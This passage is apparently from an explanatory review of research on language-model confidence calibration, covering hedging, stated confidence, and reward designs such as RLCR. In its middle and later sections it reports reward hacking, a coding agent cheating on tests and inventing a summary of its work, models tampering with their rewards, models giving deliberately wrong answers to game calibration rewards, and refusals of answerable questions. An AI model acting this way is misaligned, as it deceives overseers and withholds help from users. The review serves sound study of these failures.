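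A model can also give conflicting estimates of its confidence in the same answers. On 99 trivia questions, the confidence that DeepSeek Flash stated along with its answers had an ECE of 0.029, so its average was within three points of the model's 91% accuracy. When Meyer and colleagues showed the model the same answers and asked for the probability that each was correct, the average was 78%, which was clearly too low. Rewording the second request moved the probabilities for between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, depending on the model and wording, so some apparent conflicts between the two kinds of estimate may be due only to phrasing.

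When a response contains mixed signals about its confidence, their effect depends on what readers conclude from them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated in long texts if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions. By this standard, a "probably" beside "95%" does no harm if readers settle on the right probability.

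*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead treats all the cues in a statement as producing one spread of perceived confidence. It represents this spread with a beta distribution, in which the mean is the typical reading and the concentration shows how much readers agree. Its score, where lower is better, penalises a false statement more when readers agree that it sounded sure. One set of false statements with a mean of 0.81 and high agreement scored 2.93, while a set with a mean of 0.66 and low agreement scored 0.49.

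This is better than averaging the cues, but it handles contradictions poorly. If half the readers follow the word and choose 0.65 while the other half follow the number and choose 0.95, their estimates form two peaks. A beta distribution can't have two peaks inside its range, so it would show broad disagreement around a value that few readers hold. The score would also penalize a false statement less if its cues contradicted each other than if readers agreed on the same average confidence.

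### Measuring how often the failures coincide

None of these studies reports how often one response contains both an overconfident claim and a needless hedge. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that researchers have generally evaluated hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately. Rates across many answers can't show how often the two failures occur together. For example, Sadi and colleagues report hedge rates for right and wrong answers, but those answers come from different responses.

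Knowing how often each of two failures occurs puts only loose limits on how often both occur in the same response. If 30% of responses contain an overconfident claim and 20% contain a needless hedge, the share with both could be anything from 0% to 20%. It would be 6% if the two were independent.

Length complicates the comparison. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being overconfident and a 5% chance of carrying a needless hedge, independently of the other claims. The chance that a response with *n* claims contains both is

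1 − 0.9^*n* − 0.95^*n* + 0.85^*n*

The two middle terms each subtract the responses that lack one of the failures, and the last term adds back those that lack both, which were subtracted twice. The result is about 8% for five claims and 56% for twenty. A high joint rate in long answers therefore would not be evidence of a common cause.

A suitable experiment could combine existing methods. Researchers would collect long answers and split them into claims, as *LoGU* (2024) and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) do. *LoGU* already sorts claims into supported, refuted and expressed as uncertain, and checks how many of the last group are truly uncertain. The researchers would then ask readers to estimate how sure each claim sounds, and measure how often the model is right when it answers the same point as a separate question 20 times.

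A claim would count as needlessly hedged if the model got it right all 20 times but readers gave it a probability below 0.7. It would count as overconfident if readers gave it at least 0.9 but the model got it right less than half the time. The joint rate is the share of responses that contain both kinds of claim. To test whether the failures coincide more often than chance would predict, researchers could shuffle the claims among responses of the same length and recalculate the joint rate. They could test for collapse by checking whether the wording within each response follows the success rates at all.

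Asking about each claim separately would be safer than comparing it with other long answers, which may leave it out. Suppose four of ten other biographies repeat a person's birthplace and six don't mention it. The agreement is 0.4 if omissions count as doubt and 1 if they don't, so a plain statement of the birthplace could look either overconfident or well judged. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Llama 3 8B's ECE on biographies was 0.100 when omissions were counted and 0.374 when they weren't.

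### A proposed common cause

In *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models* (April 2026), independent researcher Phan proposes that several failures have one cause and can combine in a single response. Phan discusses a different set of failures: sycophancy, confident fabrication and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to capture. Only confident fabrication is plainly a form of overconfidence. Phan also uses "uncertainty collapse" differently, to mean that a model resolves its doubt by writing something confident and coherent but unjustified.

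The proposed mechanism starts with snowballing. If a model writes "The study was published in 2019 and found" without information about any relevant study, it becomes more certain about how to continue but no better informed. Phan calls this autoregressive self-stabilisation and thinks post-training makes it hard to reverse. Some research on older, smaller models suggests that a base model can return to a wide range of continuations after an early error. To return to doubt, a post-trained model would have to produce the kind of text that training has penalised.

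On this account, the kind of uncertainty determines which failure follows. If a user has stated an opinion, agreeing with it is the easiest way to continue. If the model lacks a fact, it invents one, and if the task is impossible, it exploits a flaw in the scoring. The failures can combine because one alone may not produce a well-rewarded answer. For example, a coding agent that has cheated on a test still has to describe its work, so it may invent a summary of what it did and present the result as the user hopes to hear it.

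Phan suggests that if training rewarded expressions of doubt, models could develop "decorative hedging", writing "I'm not sure, but" and then making a confident claim anyway. Such hedging without cause isn't one of the three failures. The responses in which models warned about a package and then wrote code for it already have a similar form, although their warnings were correct.

### The predicted difference in entropy

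Phan predicts that when a post-trained model fabricates an answer to an unanswerable question, token entropy (the model's uncertainty about its next word) will fall while semantic entropy (the variation in meaning between repeated answers) stays high. Both should be low when the model knows the answer, and both should be high when a base model faces the same unanswerable question. The prediction doesn't cover falsehoods that a model has learned, because the model repeats them consistently.

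That exclusion may cover many errors. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three.

The two entropies also can't vary as freely as the proposal implies. Let *M* be the meaning of a response and *H_t* the token entropy at position *t*. Because the text determines the meaning,

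*H*(*M*) ≤ Σ E[*H_t*]

where E is the average over the responses the model might write. If the five stories about the bridge are equally likely, their semantic entropy is about 1.61, so the token entropies along the response must add up to at least that much on average. The doubt has to appear somewhere before the model commits itself. But over 100 tokens, it could average as little as 0.016 per token, which would be easy to miss.

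Any model that writes one word at a time can therefore show low token entropy late in a response and high semantic entropy between responses, so this combination alone doesn't show that post-training is responsible. That claim depends on the comparison with base models, and Phan accepts that it would fail if base and post-trained models showed the same pattern over time.

Existing results are compatible with parts of the prediction. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning raised the probability of right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that in long scientific answers, signals taken from a single answer stopped being useful after instruction tuning, while agreement between answers stayed calibrated. The researchers say they haven't established the mechanism.

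### Steering evidence and rival explanations

Phan's evidence that the failures are linked comes mostly from other people's experiments, especially those of Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions in its hidden states that correspond to emotions. Moving from less to more "desperate" raised reward hacking from about 5% to 70%. Adding "calm" cut it from about 65% to 10% but increased sycophancy. Suppressing "loving" reduced sycophancy but made the model harsh. Phan infers that blocking one failure makes another more likely, because training has given the model no stable way to remain uncertain.

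These results show trade-offs, but none of the paper's emotion-steering results measures the two entropies or fabrication, the failure closest to overconfidence. The trade-offs may also come from crude steering. Phan cites other work that suppressed sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement largely intact, and acknowledges that this weakens the case for an unavoidable trade-off.

The paper considers three simpler explanations:

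- **A shared training cause.** Preference training might reward confidence and so produce each failure separately. Phan objects that this wouldn't explain why reducing one failure increases another. But a reward that favours both agreement and accuracy could produce such a trade-off without any common process during writing.
- **Separate mechanisms.** The failures might affect each other only because they use the same network. Phan would then expect irregular side effects, and points instead to an experiment in which models trained on flattery went on to tamper with their own rewards. That shows transfer during training, not a combination within one response.
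- **Snowballing alone.** Early mistakes might lead to later ones in any language model, with no contribution from post-training. Phan cites the finding by Leng and colleagues that preference-trained models are more overconfident. In their own training runs, however, ordinary PPO had little effect on stated confidence.

In a later experiment, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* found that asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. This fits the idea that post-training teaches models to produce whatever looks well supported. But fabrication didn't rise most where the study had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate, and plain instruction-following could also explain the results. The paper concludes that fake citations are possibly a form of reward hacking, but that this is not proven.

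Phan states that the proposal's core predictions remain untested. The most relevant of the paper's 12 predictions is that inducing sycophancy or fabrication in the first sentence of a response should make the other more likely later in that response. To test this, researchers could make a model open with either unjustified agreement or a neutral sentence of the same length, then count the invented claims that follow. The topic and the facts requested would have to be the same in both cases. Otherwise, a difference in the counts might come from the content of the first sentence rather than from a shared mechanism.

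## Repairs and the failures they create

Since a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence, an obvious repair is to score the stated confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses what could be wrong with its answer and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

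*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and the second is the squared error that the Brier score averages.

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², which equals 2*c* − *c*², and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*(2*c* − *c*²) − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

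The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so the model earns the most on average, *p*², by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.49 and stating 1 earns 0.40.

RLCR still rewards accuracy, because the best possible expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, the chance of being right. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to that reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. A right-or-wrong reward adds 0.1 in both cases, so RLCR gives a model less reason to attempt answers that are unlikely to be right.

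### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model that estimates whether the first model's answer is right.

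| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

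RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it roughly halved the error, to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. When trained on mathematics instead, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

The second row also bears on whether right-or-wrong scoring causes overconfidence. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that average confidence rose from about 93% before training to nearly 100% after it, on both HotpotQA and the other sets. Part of the rise may come from how the researchers measured the right-or-wrong model's confidence. They added a half-finished sentence about confidence to the end of its response.

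Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. The model trained with a right-or-wrong reward still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to analyse its uncertainty.

The results behind these averages differ widely between question sets. On a set of commonsense questions where every method got about 90% right, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward looked well calibrated because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. The gains were also smaller in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.23, from 0.36 with the right-or-wrong reward, and the AUROC reached only 0.58.

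### The same reward at Berkeley, and a marker during reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, 2026) reward a right answer with 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one with −*c*², where *c* is the model's stated confidence. This is algebraically the same as the RLCR reward. On factual questions, training lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358.

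Lowering confidence on every answer could have produced much of that drop, but the Brier score suggests that the model also learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 35.8% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.358 would score 0.358 × 0.642, or about 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166. Before training, 88.6% of its errors came with a confidence above 0.7, and afterwards only 3.9% did. Its confidence in right answers also fell.

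A number at the end of a response arrives too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model to write a marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. Another program can respond to the marker by looking up evidence before the model commits itself. The reward depended on both the answer and the marker:

| | No marker | Marker |
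|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If a response has probability *p* of being right, it earns an average reward of 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. A response with the marker therefore earns a higher average reward when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. Like the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, this reward trains a model only to signal whether its chance of being right is above or below a single threshold.

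Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38.0% to 58.7% across six sets of questions. Average accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but probably much of that gain came from the increase in responses that ended with an answer in the required format, from 58.9% to 99.9%.

The researchers then added a probe of the model's hidden states to decide which markers should trigger a search. This system caught 576 of 653 wrong answers on their development questions. About 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong, which implies that it also flagged around 116 correct ones. An unnecessary search does little harm, but a user who saw those markers would see correct answers presented as doubtful.

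### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Rewarding only calibration can destroy a model's accuracy. Without the correctness term of the RLCR reward, the best average reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. A model can therefore earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues used only this reward to continue training a model they had already trained with a right-or-wrong reward. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and both its accuracy and its ECE fell to zero.

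The training avoided this by applying the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not to the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the ECE fell to 0.08 as overconfidence decreased. But the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would have scored by stating 62% confidence every time.

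*Rewarding Doubt*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses a logarithmic reward for confidence. A right answer earns log *c* and a wrong one earns log(1 − *c*). The best report is again *p*, but this reward penalises confident errors much more heavily than squared error does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under squared error. At 100% the loss would be infinite, so the method clips the confidence. According to Damani and colleagues, this approach optimises only calibration, though *Rewarding Doubt* also reports that applying the reward only to the confidence part of the response can protect accuracy.

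Adding a reward for right answers doesn't always remove the incentive to answer wrongly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that it depends on how the two parts are weighted. If the squared error counts double, the best average reward becomes

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p*² − *p*

This is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by giving one on any question it would probably get wrong. If a right answer earns one point and the reward for confidence is logarithmic and unclipped, the model scores higher this way whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

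Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with the doubled penalty on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. Compared with training on the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions, from 42.5% to 23.2% on medium ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. The model often answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some of those replies may have been reasonable, since the evidence was missing, but the model evidently gave the same reply to many questions it could have answered. With the standard RLCR weighting, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the right-or-wrong result at every difficulty level.

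The incentive doesn't always have much effect. Doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. A developer who looked only at the calibration scores would see no problem in either case.

Rewards also changed how often models declined to answer. Before training, Qwen3 4B declined 26.6% of the hard questions. The right-or-wrong reward cut this to 6.0%, as expected from the guessing account. The RLCR reward left it at 25.1%, which is consistent with the small reward it gives for answers that are unlikely to be right, but accuracy on those questions was slightly lower (18.9% against 21.3%). In Gemma 4 E2B, however, both rewards nearly eliminated abstention, cutting it from 41.7% to 0.3% and 3.3% respectively.

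### From overconfident to underconfident

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that all score best when the model reports the true chance, but that penalise misses differently. The RLCR reward is symmetric, so it penalises overstating the chance by ten points as much as understating it by ten. Other rewards penalise one direction more than the other. The table lists the rewards from the one that penalises overconfidence least to the one that penalises it most, with results for Gemma 4 E2B on the altered HotpotQA questions. The last three columns give average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

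| Reward | Accuracy | Gap, all | Gap, easy | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% | +46.3 | +40.7 | +50.6 |
| Right-or-wrong | 39.8% | +58.6 | +35.2 | +81.1 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 43.1% | +39.3 | +28.0 | +51.8 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 43.0% | +8.9 | +8.8 | +13.5 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 41.6% | +8.9 | +10.9 | +9.6 |
| RLCR | 41.9% | −6.0 | −17.5 | +6.0 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 41.3% | +9.3 | +11.2 | +11.5 |
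| Underconfidence-4 | 43.5% | +1.8 | +3.5 | +5.9 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 40.7% | +1.9 | −1.6 | +7.5 |

The broad trend matches the theory, but the later rows don't follow the predicted order. RLCR produced the only model that was underconfident overall, although three other rewards should have pushed further in that direction. Differences of a few points between neighbouring rewards may therefore reflect the training run more than the reward.

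The RLCR row shows one failure replacing another. The model got 64.5% of the easy questions right with an average confidence of 47%, and 21.0% of the hard ones right with an average confidence of 27%. Its confidence fell on the hard questions, but by less than its accuracy did. It was therefore underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, the same pattern Michael and colleagues found in released models. Most of this pattern is not visible in the average gap of 6 points.

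In some runs, Qwen2.5 3B's average confidence settled near 0.1 and stayed there for hundreds of training steps, even as its accuracy improved. In one response, the model named the company that produced a television series and attributed the answer directly to one of its sources, but gave a confidence of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues think the model treated the scale as running from 0 to 10, and that training reinforced the mistake because the lower number received a higher reward.

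The arithmetic supports this for the RLCR reward. A stated confidence of 0.1 earns 0.2*p* − 0.01 on average, and a stated confidence of 1 earns 2*p* − 1. The lower confidence earns more whenever *p* is below 0.55, as it was for many of these questions. But the same thing happened in a run with the right-or-wrong reward, where the stated number has no effect on the score, so the explanation can't cover every case. The researchers left these runs out of their main results and repeated them, and the problem mostly disappeared. Still, the original runs show that a repair can make a model state low confidence in an answer its own analysis treats as settled.

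### Whether stated confidence spreads out

A calibration reward should also reduce collapsed uncertainty, since a single confidence score can't fit both easy and hard questions. Damani and colleagues report that their RLCR model used the whole range of scores, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, while the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward gave almost all its answers scores between 0.9 and 1.

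Wang and colleagues later trained Qwen3-8B with a similar reward and found that its stated confidence on mathematics was still concentrated, with an effective number of only about seven values. The two findings can be reconciled because Damani and colleagues sorted confidence into ten bins. Seven favoured values spread across the scale could fill seven of those bins and look like a healthy distribution.

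The two studies also used different starting models and group sizes. Damani and colleagues began with a base model and sampled 32 responses per question, while Wang and colleagues began with a post-trained model and sampled eight. Training can only reinforce confidence values that appear in the sampled responses, and a value the model gives 2% of the time has about a 48% chance of appearing in a group of 32 and about a 15% chance in a group of eight.

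Where in its response the model states its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* describes a setup in which confidence stated before the reasoning received only a weak training signal. The estimates collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered.

### What calibration training teaches

Lower calibration error doesn't show what a model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained each of ten open-weight models, together with a probe on its hidden states, to predict how well it would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions were about science, medicine or arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

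The researchers compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the original model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if another option is right.

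The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. But on most subjects, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (how reliably a model chose the same answer) than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model stated high confidence on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

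Arithmetic was the exception, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical ones came from separate specialities. Models trained on arithmetic also went back to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across individual questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction followed consistency. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later, but accuracy only on questions close to the training data.

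Yax and colleagues compare the first skill to looking inward and the second to learning one's record on a subject, as an outside observer could. A model has no direct access to the truth, so the agreement among its own answers may be its best general guide to whether they are correct. This guide fails on the most misleading errors, where the model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time.

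This may limit RLCR too, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Yax and colleagues trained by regression, with no reward, and the retrained models could no longer answer questions. The models were all fairly small and did not reason first. If the result also applies to RLCR, narrowing a model's answers before calibration training would worsen the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer looks consistent whether or not it is right.

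### Training the wording

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, makes no attempt to detect such errors. It teaches a model to hedge according to its internal confidence, without any information about which answers are right. The researchers build the training examples in five steps:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
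3. Estimate the confidence in each claim as the share of the model's other responses that don't contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge to match, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90.
5. Write the hedge into the claim and put the response back together.

The researchers used ten responses per question and skipped the second step because nearly all the short answers made a single claim. If seven of the ten responses name the same film director, each of those seven matches six of the other nine, so it gets a confidence of 0.67 and the hedge "likely". Fine-tuning on all ten hedged responses teaches the model the hedging wording, and the model still gives each answer about as often as before.

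On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects, this raised the faithfulness of OLMo 2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9%. On two other question sets, faithfulness rose by a similar amount and accuracy fell by up to 3.3 points. Simply prompting the model to hedge raised its faithfulness on PopQA only to 0.58.

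The repair made the tuned model less faithful than the original on 94 of 932 questions. The largest drops came where the model was internally confident but worded its answer too weakly. Where the answer was reliably right, this hedging was unnecessary.

The other problem comes from the phrases that express the lowest confidence. The tuned model called more than half of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." If ten attempts give ten different names, each name should get a low probability. But to a reader who asked who directed the film, the sentence seems to confidently rule out Michell, when the model has no reliable answer. "I don't know" would serve the reader better.

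*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) separates estimating confidence from putting it into words. The model first learns to give a numerical confidence score for each sentence. The reward combines accuracy, calibration, format and how closely the scores match the agreement among repeated answers.

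The metacognitive part asks the model to predict its own faithfulness. Let *F* be the share of sentences whose numbers come close enough to the internal confidence, and *F̂* the model's prediction of that share. The researchers calculate

*Z* = 1 − (*F̂* − *F*)²

When a response is more faithful than the average for its group, the method multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the share of sentences that match. If four of five sentences match, a prediction of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 1.99 and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.64. Finally, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the response with hedges that fit the numbers.

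The table shows averages over ten question sets. The faithfulness score is a modified version of the one above, again with 1 as perfect.

| Method | Faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
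| With the multiplier, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With the multiplier, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Rewriting the numbers as hedges lowered Llama's faithfulness by 0.02 and left Qwen's at 0.83. The method also worked on kinds of questions very different from those in PopQA, the only dataset Liu and colleagues trained on for these results.

The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is less certain. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63%, but the 63% is for Qwen3-8B, which ordinary reinforcement learning made slightly less faithful. The gain for Llama was about 9%. The multiplier is also never below 1, so part of the benefit could come from giving faithfulness more weight, regardless of what the model predicts about itself.

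Both methods train a model to express more confidence when its repeated answers agree, so the model learns to state its consistent errors firmly. The Faithful Uncertainty Tuning paper acknowledges that the method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

### What each repair trades

Several repairs from earlier sections have similar tradeoffs, and the table lists them with the newer ones. Each risk in the table either appeared in at least one experiment or follows directly from how the method works. A careful developer may avoid some of them.

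| Repair | Failure it reduces | Failure it risks |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR reward | Overconfidence in stated numbers | Too little confidence on easy questions, and firm errors that escape notice |
| Calibration reward without enough credit for right answers | Overconfidence | Deliberately wrong or empty answers |
| Marker during reasoning | Errors with no warning | Warnings on right answers |
| CalibSFT | Collapsed stated confidence | Weaker ranking of right and wrong answers outside mathematics, when used alone |
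| PPO-M and PPO-C | Overconfidence learned from a reward model | Lower numbers that are no more informative |
| Presenting the answer as the user's | Overconfidence in the model's own answers | Lower confidence in right answers too |
| Refusal training | Wrong answers | Refusals of questions the model could answer |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Wording firmer than internal confidence | Hedges that are too weak, and firm wording for consistent errors |
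| Metacognitive feedback with rewriting | Numbers and wording that don't match internal confidence | Firm wording for consistent errors |
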